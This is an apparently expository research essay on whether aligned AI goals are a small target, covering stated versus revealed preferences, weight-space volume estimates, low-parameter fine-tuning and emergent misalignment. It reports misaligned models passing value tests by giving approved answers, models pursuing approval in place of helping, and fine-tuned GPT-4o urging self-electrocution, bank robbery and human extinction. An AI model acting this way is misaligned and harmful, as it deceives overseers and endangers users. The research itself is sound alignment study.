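Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse with their decisions in detailed scenarios. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that this and similar research found substantial differences between models' stated and revealed preferences. *Knowing But Not Doing* found only a weak match between claimed values and the values shown in choices, both for models and for the human participants.

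Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly, not just choose them in written scenarios. They asked their seven models to write essays, grant proposals and incident reports and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. That outcome came from either the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other models then judged which piece was better without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

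| What the prompts compared | How often the first side won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no clear difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell. The models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so a value that training targets directly may affect a model's work even if its ranking of countries or policies doesn't.

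This is good evidence against treating a model's consistent ranking as a list of its goals, but it covers only a few kinds of preference. A person who slightly preferred one charity to another might write an equally good essay for either, and a model may give little weight to a sponsor who exists only in a prompt. Zhou and Ackerman mention an experiment by other researchers in which models' preferences did predict the donations they recommended and the requests they refused. In Mazeika and colleagues' experiments, the largest models picked their highest-ranked option in just over 60% of open-ended questions.

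Models may also differ more in what they do than in what they say. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites research showing that models state nearly identical values, but their behaviour diverged in its own experiments, where they acted freely as agents. Counting dimensions from models' answers could therefore underestimate how many are needed to describe their actions. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) adds that a model's preferences may belong to the persona it has adopted and change when it adopts another, so a test of the usual assistant persona doesn't cover everything the same network can do.

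Good answers are weaker evidence about a model's goals than bad answers. Suppose 99% of models with acceptable goals would pass a test of expressed values, and 90% of models with unacceptable goals would pass too, because they know which answers people approve of. Passing then raises the odds that a model's goals are acceptable by only 10%, while failing raises the odds that they are unacceptable tenfold. Adding questions helps little if the same knowledge lets a model with unacceptable goals pass all of them.

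## Measuring the volume of good networks in weight space

A language model's answers are weak evidence about its goals, but researchers can also study its weights. They can change the weights slightly, check whether the network still behaves the same way, and estimate how much of weight space contains networks that perform equally well. The estimated volumes are extremely small, yet ordinary training reaches them.

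### The region around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, usually drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability that weights drawn at random from this starting distribution would produce a network that behaves almost exactly like the trained one, which they call the trained network's *local volume*.

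Scherlis and Belrose defined "almost exactly" using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two networks' predictions differ. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the KL divergence is zero if two models always give the same probabilities. They allowed an average divergence of up to 0.01 nats, which roughly means that the new network gives 1% less probability to the tokens the trained network would produce. They also required every network on the straight line between the two to stay within this limit.

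They compared predictions on only 20 passages of text (10,926 tokens), so the region may include networks that behave very differently in situations the passages don't cover.

To measure the region, they started at the trained network, picked a random direction in weight space and found how far they could go before the predictions differed too much. They did this for many directions. In two dimensions, the area of such a region is proportional to the average squared distance to its edge. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of the distance raised to the power of n. (Scherlis and Belrose also weighted each part of the region by its probability under the starting distribution.)

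With 31 million dimensions, a direction in which the edge is 1% farther away adds about 10^134,000 times as much to the average. A few directions in which the edge is very far away can therefore account for nearly all of the volume, and a random sample will probably miss them.

The error can be large even in a smaller example, such as a stretched sphere with 1,000 axes, where 500 have a half-length of 1 and 500 have a half-length of 10. In a typical random direction, the edge is about 1.4 from the centre. The real shape has about 10^352 times the volume of a sphere with that radius. The method would be right on average over all directions, but almost any sample anybody could take would give an answer that is far too low.

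Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by sampling more often from directions in which changing the weights has little effect, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, already stores the information needed to guess these directions. The new estimates were much larger, which almost certainly makes them better, because the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of k is at most 1/k. But they say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

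### What the Pythia figure shows

The estimated volume for Pythia 31M is about one part in 10^(3.6 × 10^8) of weight space, a number with 360 million zeros. Picking the network out would take about 1.2 billion bits of information. Nobody could find it by drawing weights at random, but training reached it, so a tiny volume alone doesn't show that a target is hard to reach.

But training didn't have to reach that particular network. Shuffling a pack of cards always produces an order that had only about one chance in 8 × 10^67 of coming up, and this isn't evidence of skill. Any network that predicted text equally well would have suited Pythia's developers, so the relevant target is the whole set of such networks.

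Some of the others are easy to count. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does, and a layer of 1,000 units has more than 10^2,567 possible orders. Including these orders hardly affects a number with 360 million zeros. Vastly more networks may predict text equally well but make different mistakes, and nobody knows how many such networks there are. Even so, the chance of drawing any good language model at random must be astronomically small, yet developers train good ones all the time.

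The estimate also depends on the starting distribution from which weights are drawn. Storing 31 million weights as 16-bit numbers, which are usually precise enough to preserve a network's behaviour, takes about 500 million bits. Tossing a coin for each bit would produce that exact file about once in 10^(1.5 × 10^8) tries. That probability is far higher than Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for the entire region around the network. Either their estimate is much too low, or the starting distribution rarely produces weights like the trained ones, or both.

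A small local volume can also mean that a network has learned a lot. Pythia's local volume fell throughout training, because a network's weights have to be set more exactly as it learns more. An AI that had learned about human values in detail might therefore occupy less of weight space than one that had learned nothing about them.

### How fast the volume shrinks

If c is the permitted difference in behaviour, or *cost*, the volume V for small c follows

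V(c) ~ c^λ

The exponent λ acts as half the effective number of dimensions. If a network has three weights but only two affect its behaviour, the loss might rise with the square of how far each of those two moves from its best value. Cutting the permitted loss by a factor of 100 then shrinks the range of each of these weights to a tenth, so the volume is 100 times smaller and λ is 1. If all three weights mattered, the volume would be 1,000 times smaller and λ would be 3/2.

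In a network with N weights, λ is therefore N/2 when every direction in weight space matters in this way. λ can be lower even if no weight is useless. Suppose a network multiplies its input by the product of two weights, and the right output is always zero. Either weight can take any value if the other is zero. Ignoring a logarithmic factor in the volume, λ is 1/2, so the two weights have an effective dimension of one.

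Earlier researchers measured λ using the error on the training task and found values below N/2. Scherlis and Belrose used the KL divergence and found that Pythia's volume shrank at about the rate expected for N/2. At that rate, making the limit ten times stricter would add about 15.5 million zeros to the 360 million. Scherlis and Belrose suggest their result is higher because the KL divergence is a stricter test, or because the starting distribution limits how far the region extends in directions that don't matter.

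The sampling method may also partly explain the result. Even if many directions in weight space have no effect on the loss, a random direction nearly always combines them with some that do. The loss then rises with the square of the distance, so the method gives N/2 unless it finds the rare directions that are almost completely flat.

Pythia's effective dimension is not a count of values, because a network could fail the KL test through changes nobody minds, such as preferring "autumn" to "fall". To count value dimensions this way, researchers would need a measure that rises only when behaviour changes in ways people care about. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring local volume on narrower sets of inputs, such as maths problems. The same method might work with moral decisions, but the result would depend on which decisions the researchers chose.

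### The volume hypothesis

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data. Some of the resulting networks also do well on new data, while others have more or less memorised the answers. According to the *volume hypothesis*, training tends to find the networks that do well on new data mainly because they fill far more of weight space than the others.

If A and B are two groups of networks that both fit the training data, the odds that training ends in A are the product of two ratios:

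odds of A over B = (volume of A ÷ volume of B) × (density in A ÷ density in B)

Density means how often training ends in a region relative to the region's volume. If region A has a million times the volume of region B, but B has ten times the density, training is still 100,000 times as likely to end in A. The volume hypothesis is that differences in volume matter more than differences in density. In its strongest form, density is the same for all networks that fit the training data equally well, which Scherlis and Belrose think is probably false for real networks. Volume matters only in comparison with the alternatives, so an acceptable network could be very likely even if its volume were one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), provided that the alternatives had smaller volumes still.

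Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, found that some weight settings of a small network fit the training data but fail badly on new data, and that these settings take up too little volume to be a likely result of training. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to do well on its training images and badly on others. By the end of training, it had a smaller local volume than a normally trained classifier.

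A more direct test is *guess and check*, drawing weights at random until a network fits the training data. If volume explains why trained networks generalise, these random networks should do about as well as trained ones. One team reported in 2022 that they did, but Peleg and Hein replied in 2024 that the result came from details of the set-up, and found that guess and check did worse than training. Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training examples, because random networks that fit more are too rare to find.

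Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got around this limit with a method from physics. The method is a random walk through weight space that avoids accuracy levels it has already visited often, so it also reaches very rare networks. They used small networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1, and estimated the typical accuracy on new images of random networks that fit all the training images.

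| Images to classify | Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent did better every time, but its lead shrank as the training data grew. Volume therefore seems to explain more of the result when there is more data, at least in these networks. Modern language models are far larger and don't restrict their weights to two values.

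How well guess and check works also depends on the network's shape. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that in simplified networks, it gets worse as the networks get wider, until it does no better than ignoring the training data. They also proved, for a more restricted case, that it gets better as layers are added, until it is perfect. So the volume hypothesis can't be true of every kind of network.

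The largest region of weight space that fits the training data may not contain the best networks. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained some networks on a small part of a set of images and others on much more of it. All of them fitted the small part, but the networks trained on more data were far better at classifying new images and occupied much smaller regions of the weights that fit the small part. Adding data shrank nearly all the regions, but those of the worse networks shrank faster, so the better networks' regions became relatively large.

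An AI that wants to help people and one that wants their approval might both fit the training data. The volume hypothesis implies that training will probably produce whichever kind fills more of weight space, and that could be the one that wants approval. Fan and colleagues' result suggests that adding training examples on which the two would behave differently could help. But developers would have to find such examples and judge the answers correctly.

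### Starting from a trained network

Local volume uses the distribution from which an untrained network starts. But developers adapting a model start from one already trained on an enormous amount of text, which changes the volume of the target.

Suppose ten weights must each be between 0.9 and 1.1. If we draw them from bell curves centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that all ten are in range is less than one in 10^189. If we centre the curves on 1 instead, the chance is 2.2%, even though the acceptable weights are the same. Maynard Smith made a similar point about proteins when he considered the neighbours of a working protein instead of all possible sequences.

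Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested how much a good starting point helps. They made 1,000 altered versions of each of several Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, by adding a small random number to each weight. They define *solution density* as the share of altered versions that beat the original on a task by at least a chosen margin. This share rose steadily with model size.

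On grade-school maths problems, none of the altered versions of the smallest model matched or beat the original, compared with 64% for the largest model. On Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. If the changes made no real difference, about half of the altered versions would match or beat the original by luck, so these percentages mainly show that large models tolerate random changes well. But the share that improved by larger margins also rose with model size, which is harder to explain by luck.

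Gan and Isola then used random guessing as a training method. They made 5,000 altered versions of a model, tested them on 200 examples of a task, kept the best 50 and chose each answer by a vote among those. They compared this with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, and with evolution strategies, which repeatedly make random changes and move towards the ones that work. All the methods used about the same amount of training computation.

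| Model and task | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Countdown | 10.8% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 60.3% | 63.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, Countdown | 64.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, grade-school maths | 79.8% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, chemistry | 38.5% | 44.7% | 49.7% | 52.9% | 42.3% |
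| OLMo 3 7B without instruction training, code | 29.1% | 57.9% | 58.5% | 61.8% | 40.5% |

Random guessing matched or beat the other methods in most comparisons, but it had the advantage of 50 votes, while the others each gave a single answer. When the other methods also used voting, they reached about 79% on Countdown with OLMo 3 7B Instruct. The success of random guessing depended mostly on the starting network, since it achieved almost nothing with networks that had not been pretrained and didn't improve a very small pretrained model.

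Some of the improvement was superficial. In a test of grade-school maths, the original Qwen2.5 3B model found the right number for 19.0% of the questions but wrote it in a format that the marking program rejected. Random guessing fixed the format of those answers, and corrected wrong answers to another 12.3% of the questions.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then achieved similar ones without changing any weights. They made many versions of a model, each time adding a fixed random amount to the score it gives each possible token, and again kept the best versions and let them vote. This raised OLMo 3 7B Instruct's accuracy on a set of competition maths questions from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when they changed the weights. They conclude that varied answers, choosing the best versions and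 voting are enough to explain the gains. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, offer another explanation, which is that adapting a model mostly takes a constant shift in its internal state.

So the success of random guessing isn't good evidence that weight space near a trained model is full of better models. Solution density is more direct evidence, because Gan and Isola measured it by testing altered models one at a time, without voting. But it is only evidence about scores on particular tests.

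### Good at one thing or good at everything

In the small-target argument, a network must meet many requirements at once, and Gan and Isola's results are less encouraging on this point. They tested 500 altered versions of each model on seven tasks and ranked the versions on each task. The versions that improved most on one task tended to do worse on others. They measured how much the rankings differed as one minus their average correlation, which is 0 if the versions rank in the same order on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated on average. This measure rose with model size, so large models have more specialists near them in weight space, and the specialists' strengths overlap less.

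A region of weight space can contain many networks that do well on individual tasks but very few that do well on all of them. If 60% of altered versions did at least as well as the original on each task, and the results were independent across tasks, only 2.8% would do so on all seven. With a hundred tasks, the share would be about one in 10^22. Random guessing avoids this problem by choosing a different group of 50 versions for each task, but a very powerful AI would need to meet all the requirements at once.

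However, "at least as well as the original" is a strict requirement. A model that loses half a percentage point in chemistry may still be good enough at it. If the original met a hundred requirements comfortably, and a random change had a 0.1% chance of breaking each one, about 90% of the altered versions would still meet them all. Gan and Isola measured which versions got better at a task, but they did not measure how many stayed good enough at everything.

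Their tasks also covered only mathematics, programming, ordering the sentences of a story and classifying chemical reactions, not values. Honesty and kindness may or may not be more closely connected in a network than algebra and chemistry are. Researchers could find out more by taking a model that passes a long list of behavioural tests, changing its weights at random and counting how many altered versions still pass every test.

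## What low-dimensional fine-tuning shows about values

Developers usually adapt a pretrained model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on examples of what they want. Fine-tuning can work even when it adjusts very few numbers, in one case only 13. Some people see this as evidence that human values have few independent dimensions. They reason that if adjusting a few numbers is enough to make a model behave well, there can't be many separate things to get right.

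### Measuring intrinsic dimension

The *intrinsic dimension* of a task is the smallest number of adjustable numbers with which training reaches a set share of full performance, often 90%. To measure it, researchers freeze a network's weights and pick d random directions in weight space. They train only d numbers, each of which sets how far the weights move along one direction, and they raise d until the network does well enough. The new weights are

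θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the list of frozen weights, z is the list of d trained numbers, and P is a fixed rule that turns those few numbers into a change to all the weights.

A network with three weights shows why this looks like a way of counting requirements. If the network succeeds whenever its weights satisfy one linear equation, the solutions form a plane in three-dimensional space. Nearly every line through the starting point crosses that plane, so training one number is enough. If the weights must satisfy two equations, the solutions form a line, which a random line through the starting point almost always misses. Training then needs two numbers, because a random plane through the starting point almost always crosses the line of solutions. The intrinsic dimension in this example equals the number of independent equations, much like k in the small-target argument.

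But a pretrained network already meets many requirements. The method doesn't count the ones it meets comfortably, because small changes to the weights won't break them. Suppose good behaviour has 100 requirements and the pretrained network already meets 97. If small changes can fix the other three, training three numbers may be enough. Surveys similarly can't detect the values that everybody shares.

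Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced this way of measuring intrinsic dimension in 2018, and Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues used it in 2020 to explain why fine-tuning language models works so well. Training along random directions is hard in large models, so researchers now often use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which the earlier findings inspired. A network stores most of its weights in tables called matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. At rank 8, it adjusts 65,536.

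### Learning maths with 13 numbers

Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in a model with 8 billion weights. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TinyLoRA that trains far fewer. It takes the strongest directions already present in each weight matrix and trains a few numbers that control how to recombine them. All the matrices can share these numbers.

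Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 grade-school maths problems with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each correct answer. The model solved 91% of the test problems with 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and 95% with 120.

It is less clear how much the model improved. Morris and colleagues give its starting score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, where they use an earlier team's figure. The gain from 13 numbers was therefore either about 15 percentage points or only about three or four. The results are more impressive when they trained the model on harder problems and averaged its scores over six maths tests:

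| Trained numbers | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 95% |
| All 7.6 billion weights | 55.2% | 100% |

These figures give two different intrinsic dimensions, depending on the threshold. 13 numbers are enough to reach 90% of the full score, but the smallest update in the table that reaches 90% of the gain has 392 numbers. On the grade-school problems, the starting score of 88.2% is already more than 90% of the fully trained score, so the first threshold would give an intrinsic dimension of zero, which doesn't mean that arithmetic has no content.

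The method also worked less well when the model learned by imitating worked solutions instead of by trial and reward. It scored 83% with 13 trained numbers and only 84% with 120. Smaller models benefited less, and training sixteen numbers gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct just 29% of the full gain on the six tests. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. Morris and colleagues say that Qwen may do better because it saw similar problems during pretraining. All their experiments used maths problems.

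They suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They also argue that rewards work better than worked solutions here because a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it about whether the answer was correct. A worked solution also contains many incidental details, such as the choice of words, and the model has no way to separate these from what matters.

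We can't infer how many requirements fine-tuning meets from how many numbers it trains. Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each have 2^208 possible settings. If each setting behaved like an independent random draw, we would expect one of them to meet 62 independent requirements that each have a one-in-ten chance of being met. Nearby settings behave alike, so the real figure is probably much lower.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured updates in bits. They rounded each number in a TinyLoRA update to one of five levels, so each number takes about 2.3 bits. Across maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the resulting models kept 84–97% of the accuracy of models trained with a much larger LoRA. The bit count excludes the pretrained model's 4 billion weights.

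Zhu and colleagues got better results when they trained the larger LoRA first and then trained the small update to imitate it than when they trained the small update directly. So even if a few numbers can describe a good change to a model, finding that change through training may take many more.

### When the same task has different dimensions

In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the maths problems the same and changed only how the training examples presented the solutions. For each format, they found the smallest LoRA that let Gemma 3 4B reach the same accuracy on its training problems.

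| What the model learned to write | Trained numbers needed | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 5.2 billion | 15% |
| A short explanation | 3.9 million | 59% |
| A short explanation with two irrelevant steps | 533 million | 50% |
| A full explanation by a larger Gemma model | 2.1 million | 67% |
| A program for a computer to run | 1.5 million | 63% |

The first figure is larger than the number of weights in the model because the two matrices in a full-rank LoRA together have more entries than the matrix they change. Among 14 formats, those that needed fewer trained numbers nearly always gave better results on new problems (rank correlation 0.93).

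The intrinsic dimension of the same set of problems therefore varied by a factor of about 3,500. These figures are also far larger than 13, although both teams used the same collection of grade-school problems. The models and thresholds were different, Prasad and colleagues trained on written solutions instead of rewards, and ordinary LoRA can't train as few as 13 numbers.

Moral training might vary in the same way. A model trained only on verdicts about difficult cases might need a far larger update than one trained on verdicts with reasons, even if the values behind the verdicts were identical, so the size of the update would not measure how many dimensions those values have.

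### Giving every input the same push

As a language model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, to the next. Gröger and colleagues adapted models by training one vector, or list of numbers, for each layer and adding it to the hidden state after that layer, using the same vectors for every input. On 17 tasks, including commonsense questions, text classification and medical exams, 18 models averaged 62.0% before training, 74.6% with these constant shifts and 74.5% with a rank-8 LoRA. In one model with 1.5 billion weights, the shifts used about 40,000 trained numbers and the LoRA used 9.2 million.

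The shift is the same for every question, so any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the frozen model. This is good evidence that most of the skill was there before fine-tuning. The same method also made models answer in French or talk like a pirate.

Gröger and colleagues also split the change that each ordinary LoRA makes into the part common to all inputs and the part that varies between them, then tested the common part alone. They included two tasks that no model could have learned in pretraining, because they had made up arbitrary rules for them. One was a letter cipher, and the other was a lookup table that paired letters with unrelated words.

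| What the LoRA taught | Share of the gain kept by the common part |
|---|---|
| Simple rules, such as repeating the last word | 92% |
| A language, format or character | 88% |
| The 17 tasks | 85% |
| The letter cipher | 84% |
| The lookup table | 64% |

The common part kept less of the gain on the lookup table than on any other task, as we would expect if a constant shift mainly brings out what the model has already learned. But it kept about as much on the cipher as on ordinary tasks, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate old knowledge from new. A constant shift can also store some new content. When Gröger and colleagues trained one directly on lookup tables, it held about 200 entries before its performance declined.

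Testing on unseen examples separates the two cases better. A constant shift trained on eight of the lookup table's 26 letters gave the right word 28% of the time for those letters and 0.1% of the time for the other 18. A shift trained on eight examples of a language, format or character achieved 59% of the improvement that 80 examples gave, all measured on new instructions. A few examples are enough when the model can already do what they illustrate, but each arbitrary fact has to be taught separately.

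Gröger and colleagues found support for this explanation by testing saved versions of OLMo 2 7B from different stages of pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, a LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but a constant shift could do so for only seven or eight. After 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well. The model had by then learned more of what it needed from pretraining, so a simpler change was enough, even though the scripts themselves were no simpler.

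A shift that improves one skill doesn't necessarily improve others. On average, each shift raised accuracy on its own task by 12.4 percentage points and lowered it on the other 16 by 0.4 points, the same drop that a random shift of equal size caused. Getting every value right might therefore take many separate shifts, unless values are more closely connected than these skills. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other ways, test that possibility more directly.

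### Preference tuning

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) studied the changes that make a model favour the answers people prefer. This is closer to human values than maths or pirate talk. The experiment used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, with 80 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Chaudhury copied the hidden states of one layer at a time from the tuned model into the base model, then measured how much this favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers. Copying only four principal components of a middle layer's hidden states had almost the same effect as copying all of them. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localised and low-rank, at least in some models.

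This is weak evidence for a small number of values. It comes from one small pair of models and very few comparisons. Chaudhury says in one place that the four components account for about 15% of the variance, and in another that they account for 98.6%. A regression linked the effect to the size of the change in only one of the 16 layers, and in that layer a larger change went with a smaller effect. The components also describe the tuned model's whole hidden state, not just how it differs from the base model, so they may carry a lot of information unrelated to preferences.

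### One direction for "elephant"

The argument from fine-tuning to values has two steps. First, fine-tuning with only a few adjustable numbers can make a model behave well, so its behaviour can go wrong in only a few independent ways. Second, if so, an acceptable goal has to meet only a few requirements, and the target is much larger than one would expect from a long list of values.

Critics object that the trained numbers select something the model has already learned and don't measure how much it contains. Similarly, a letter and a digit can select a symphony on a jukebox, but the symphony contains far more information than those two characters.

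The same is true of concepts inside a language model. A model probably has one direction, or very few, in its hidden states for "elephant", and moving along that direction makes its output more about elephants. But you couldn't explain elephants to an alien by sending it the distance to move, which is a single number. That number is useful only to a network that has already learned about trunks, tusks and herds. A direction for "good" would likewise depend on everything the network had learned about goodness.

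The objection can be made exact using *description length*, the number of bits needed to specify something to a receiver, given what the receiver already has. A 13-number update takes 208 bits to specify to a receiver that has the pretrained model. A receiver starting with nothing would also need the model, or at least the parts of it that the update relies on. The small updates in these experiments therefore have short descriptions only for a receiver that already has the model.

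Specifying even a single direction takes more than one number if the receiver doesn't already know the direction. Gröger and colleagues found that their shifts typically kept at least 90% of their effect when rotated by up to 34°. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, though, only about one direction in 10^254 lies within 34° of any given one. Training still finds such directions easily because each example gives a signal about which way to move.

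One reply to the elephant objection is that a model's concept of goodness can't be enormous, because it has to fit inside the model. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 gigabytes. Those 8 gigabytes also have to hold grammar, geography, programming and everything else the model has learned, so its concept of goodness must be smaller. On this view, values may be complicated, but only up to a limit.

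The reply is correct, but the limit is very loose. Eight gigabytes is 64 billion bits, while a hundred independent requirements, each with a one-in-ten chance of being met, together take 332 bits. The model could hold about 19 billion such requirements. The limit would be more informative if researchers could measure what share of the weights a model uses for moral judgments. Even then, it would apply to human values only if the model had learned them accurately.

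### If pretraining has learned human values well

Given the elephant objection, small updates don't show that values are simple. That doesn't mean developers face a tiny target. They start with a pretrained model, so the relevant quantity is how much they have to add to it.

Suppose human values have a hundred independent requirements, and a model has learned from human writing to play a thousand characters, one of which meets them all. Specifying the values from scratch would take 332 bits if each requirement has a 0.1 chance of being met at random, but picking out the right character takes only about 10 bits. The hundred requirements are then almost perfectly correlated across the goals that fine-tuning can easily produce, because choosing that character satisfies all of them. Human values would still be complex, but their complexity would no longer be a reason to expect failure.

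Developers would still need training that rewards the right character more than the other 999, and they would have to prevent later training from replacing it. These could be hard problems, but adding more values to the list wouldn't make them exponentially harder.

### If it has learned a near substitute

A model might instead have learned something close to human values, such as what people approve of or what sounds kind, and fine-tuning could select that just as easily. Suppose a model has one direction for helping people and another for winning their approval. The two lead to the same action in 995 of 1,000 training cases, and helping is right in all 1,000. Training a single number can then give 100% accuracy if it selects the first direction, or 99.5% if it selects the second. Both pass a 90% threshold, so the measured intrinsic dimension is one whichever direction the model uses.

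Training even fewer parameters can't reveal the difference. Revealing it again requires cases where helping and winning approval conflict, and a threshold much stricter than 90%. In the maths experiments, just changing the threshold from 90% of the full score to 90% of the gain raised the parameter count from 13 to 392.

How hard the substitute is to correct depends on what else the model has learned. If the model also has an accurate concept of helping people, a few well-chosen examples might be enough to make it use that concept instead, just as eight examples produced much of the change in character or language. If that concept is missing, the training data has to supply it. In the worst case, the missing part of human values would be like the lookup table, with no general rule to infer, and the model would get right only the cases that developers thought to include.

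## Emergent misalignment: one change that moves many values

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*. This result bears directly on the small-target argument's third premise, that value dimensions are independent. If training a model on one bad behavior causes many others, its values are connected in some way, and training it on one good behavior might improve its other behavior too.

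### From insecure code to bank robbery

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the fine-tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two of Betley's controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code with an educational framing. The second control suggests that security flaws alone don't cause misalignment. A good teacher might write unsafe code for a lesson, but only a careless or hostile person would give it to somebody without a warning. The model apparently learned something about the kind of character it was playing.

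The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and its size varies a lot between models and datasets. Most later studies measure it with a small set of Betley's open-ended questions, often eight. Domingues and colleagues found that, on average across eight open-weight models (models whose weights anybody can download), fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0% on those eight questions, while fine-tuning on bad financial advice produced 18%.

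Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). To match the 6,000 coding requests in Betley's dataset, they generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. They wrote good and bad answers to each question and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on them. Every set of bad answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the good sets did. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

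Wang and colleagues saw the same thing when they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers instead of training it on examples of them. A reward carries very little information about how to be malicious, so they infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Something similar may be true of arithmetic, since the 13-number updates taught a model to solve maths problems.

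Another possibility is that any fine-tuning weakens a model's earlier safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some, which is some evidence for this explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got about as much misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

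### How much one direction carries

The simplest explanation for so many behaviours changing together is that they all depend on one direction in the model's hidden states. Several teams have looked for such a direction.

Turner and colleagues (2025), whose work Wang and colleagues summarise, tried to cause emergent misalignment with as small a change as possible, and got down to a rank-1 LoRA on a single weight matrix. They found that models with only 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers were coherent. Using similar models, Soligo and colleagues (2025) subtracted the average hidden state during good answers from the average during bad ones. Adding the resulting direction to a well-behaved model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them better behaved. But the same study also found separate directions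 for particular kinds of misalignment. In one broadly misaligned model with several rank-1 updates, different updates seemed to specialise in different kinds.

Wang and colleagues searched more widely, using a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few *features* from a fixed set of 2.1 million. Each feature has its own direction, and many correspond to a recognisable theme. The researchers picked the 1,000 features that became most active after training on bad answers, then tested each one by adding its direction to GPT-4o's hidden states, a method called *steering*.

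Of the ten features that stood out, the most powerful responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona. Steering towards it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity alone perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the training subjects. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. The features are more alike than random ones, but the other nine aren't copies of the toxic persona.

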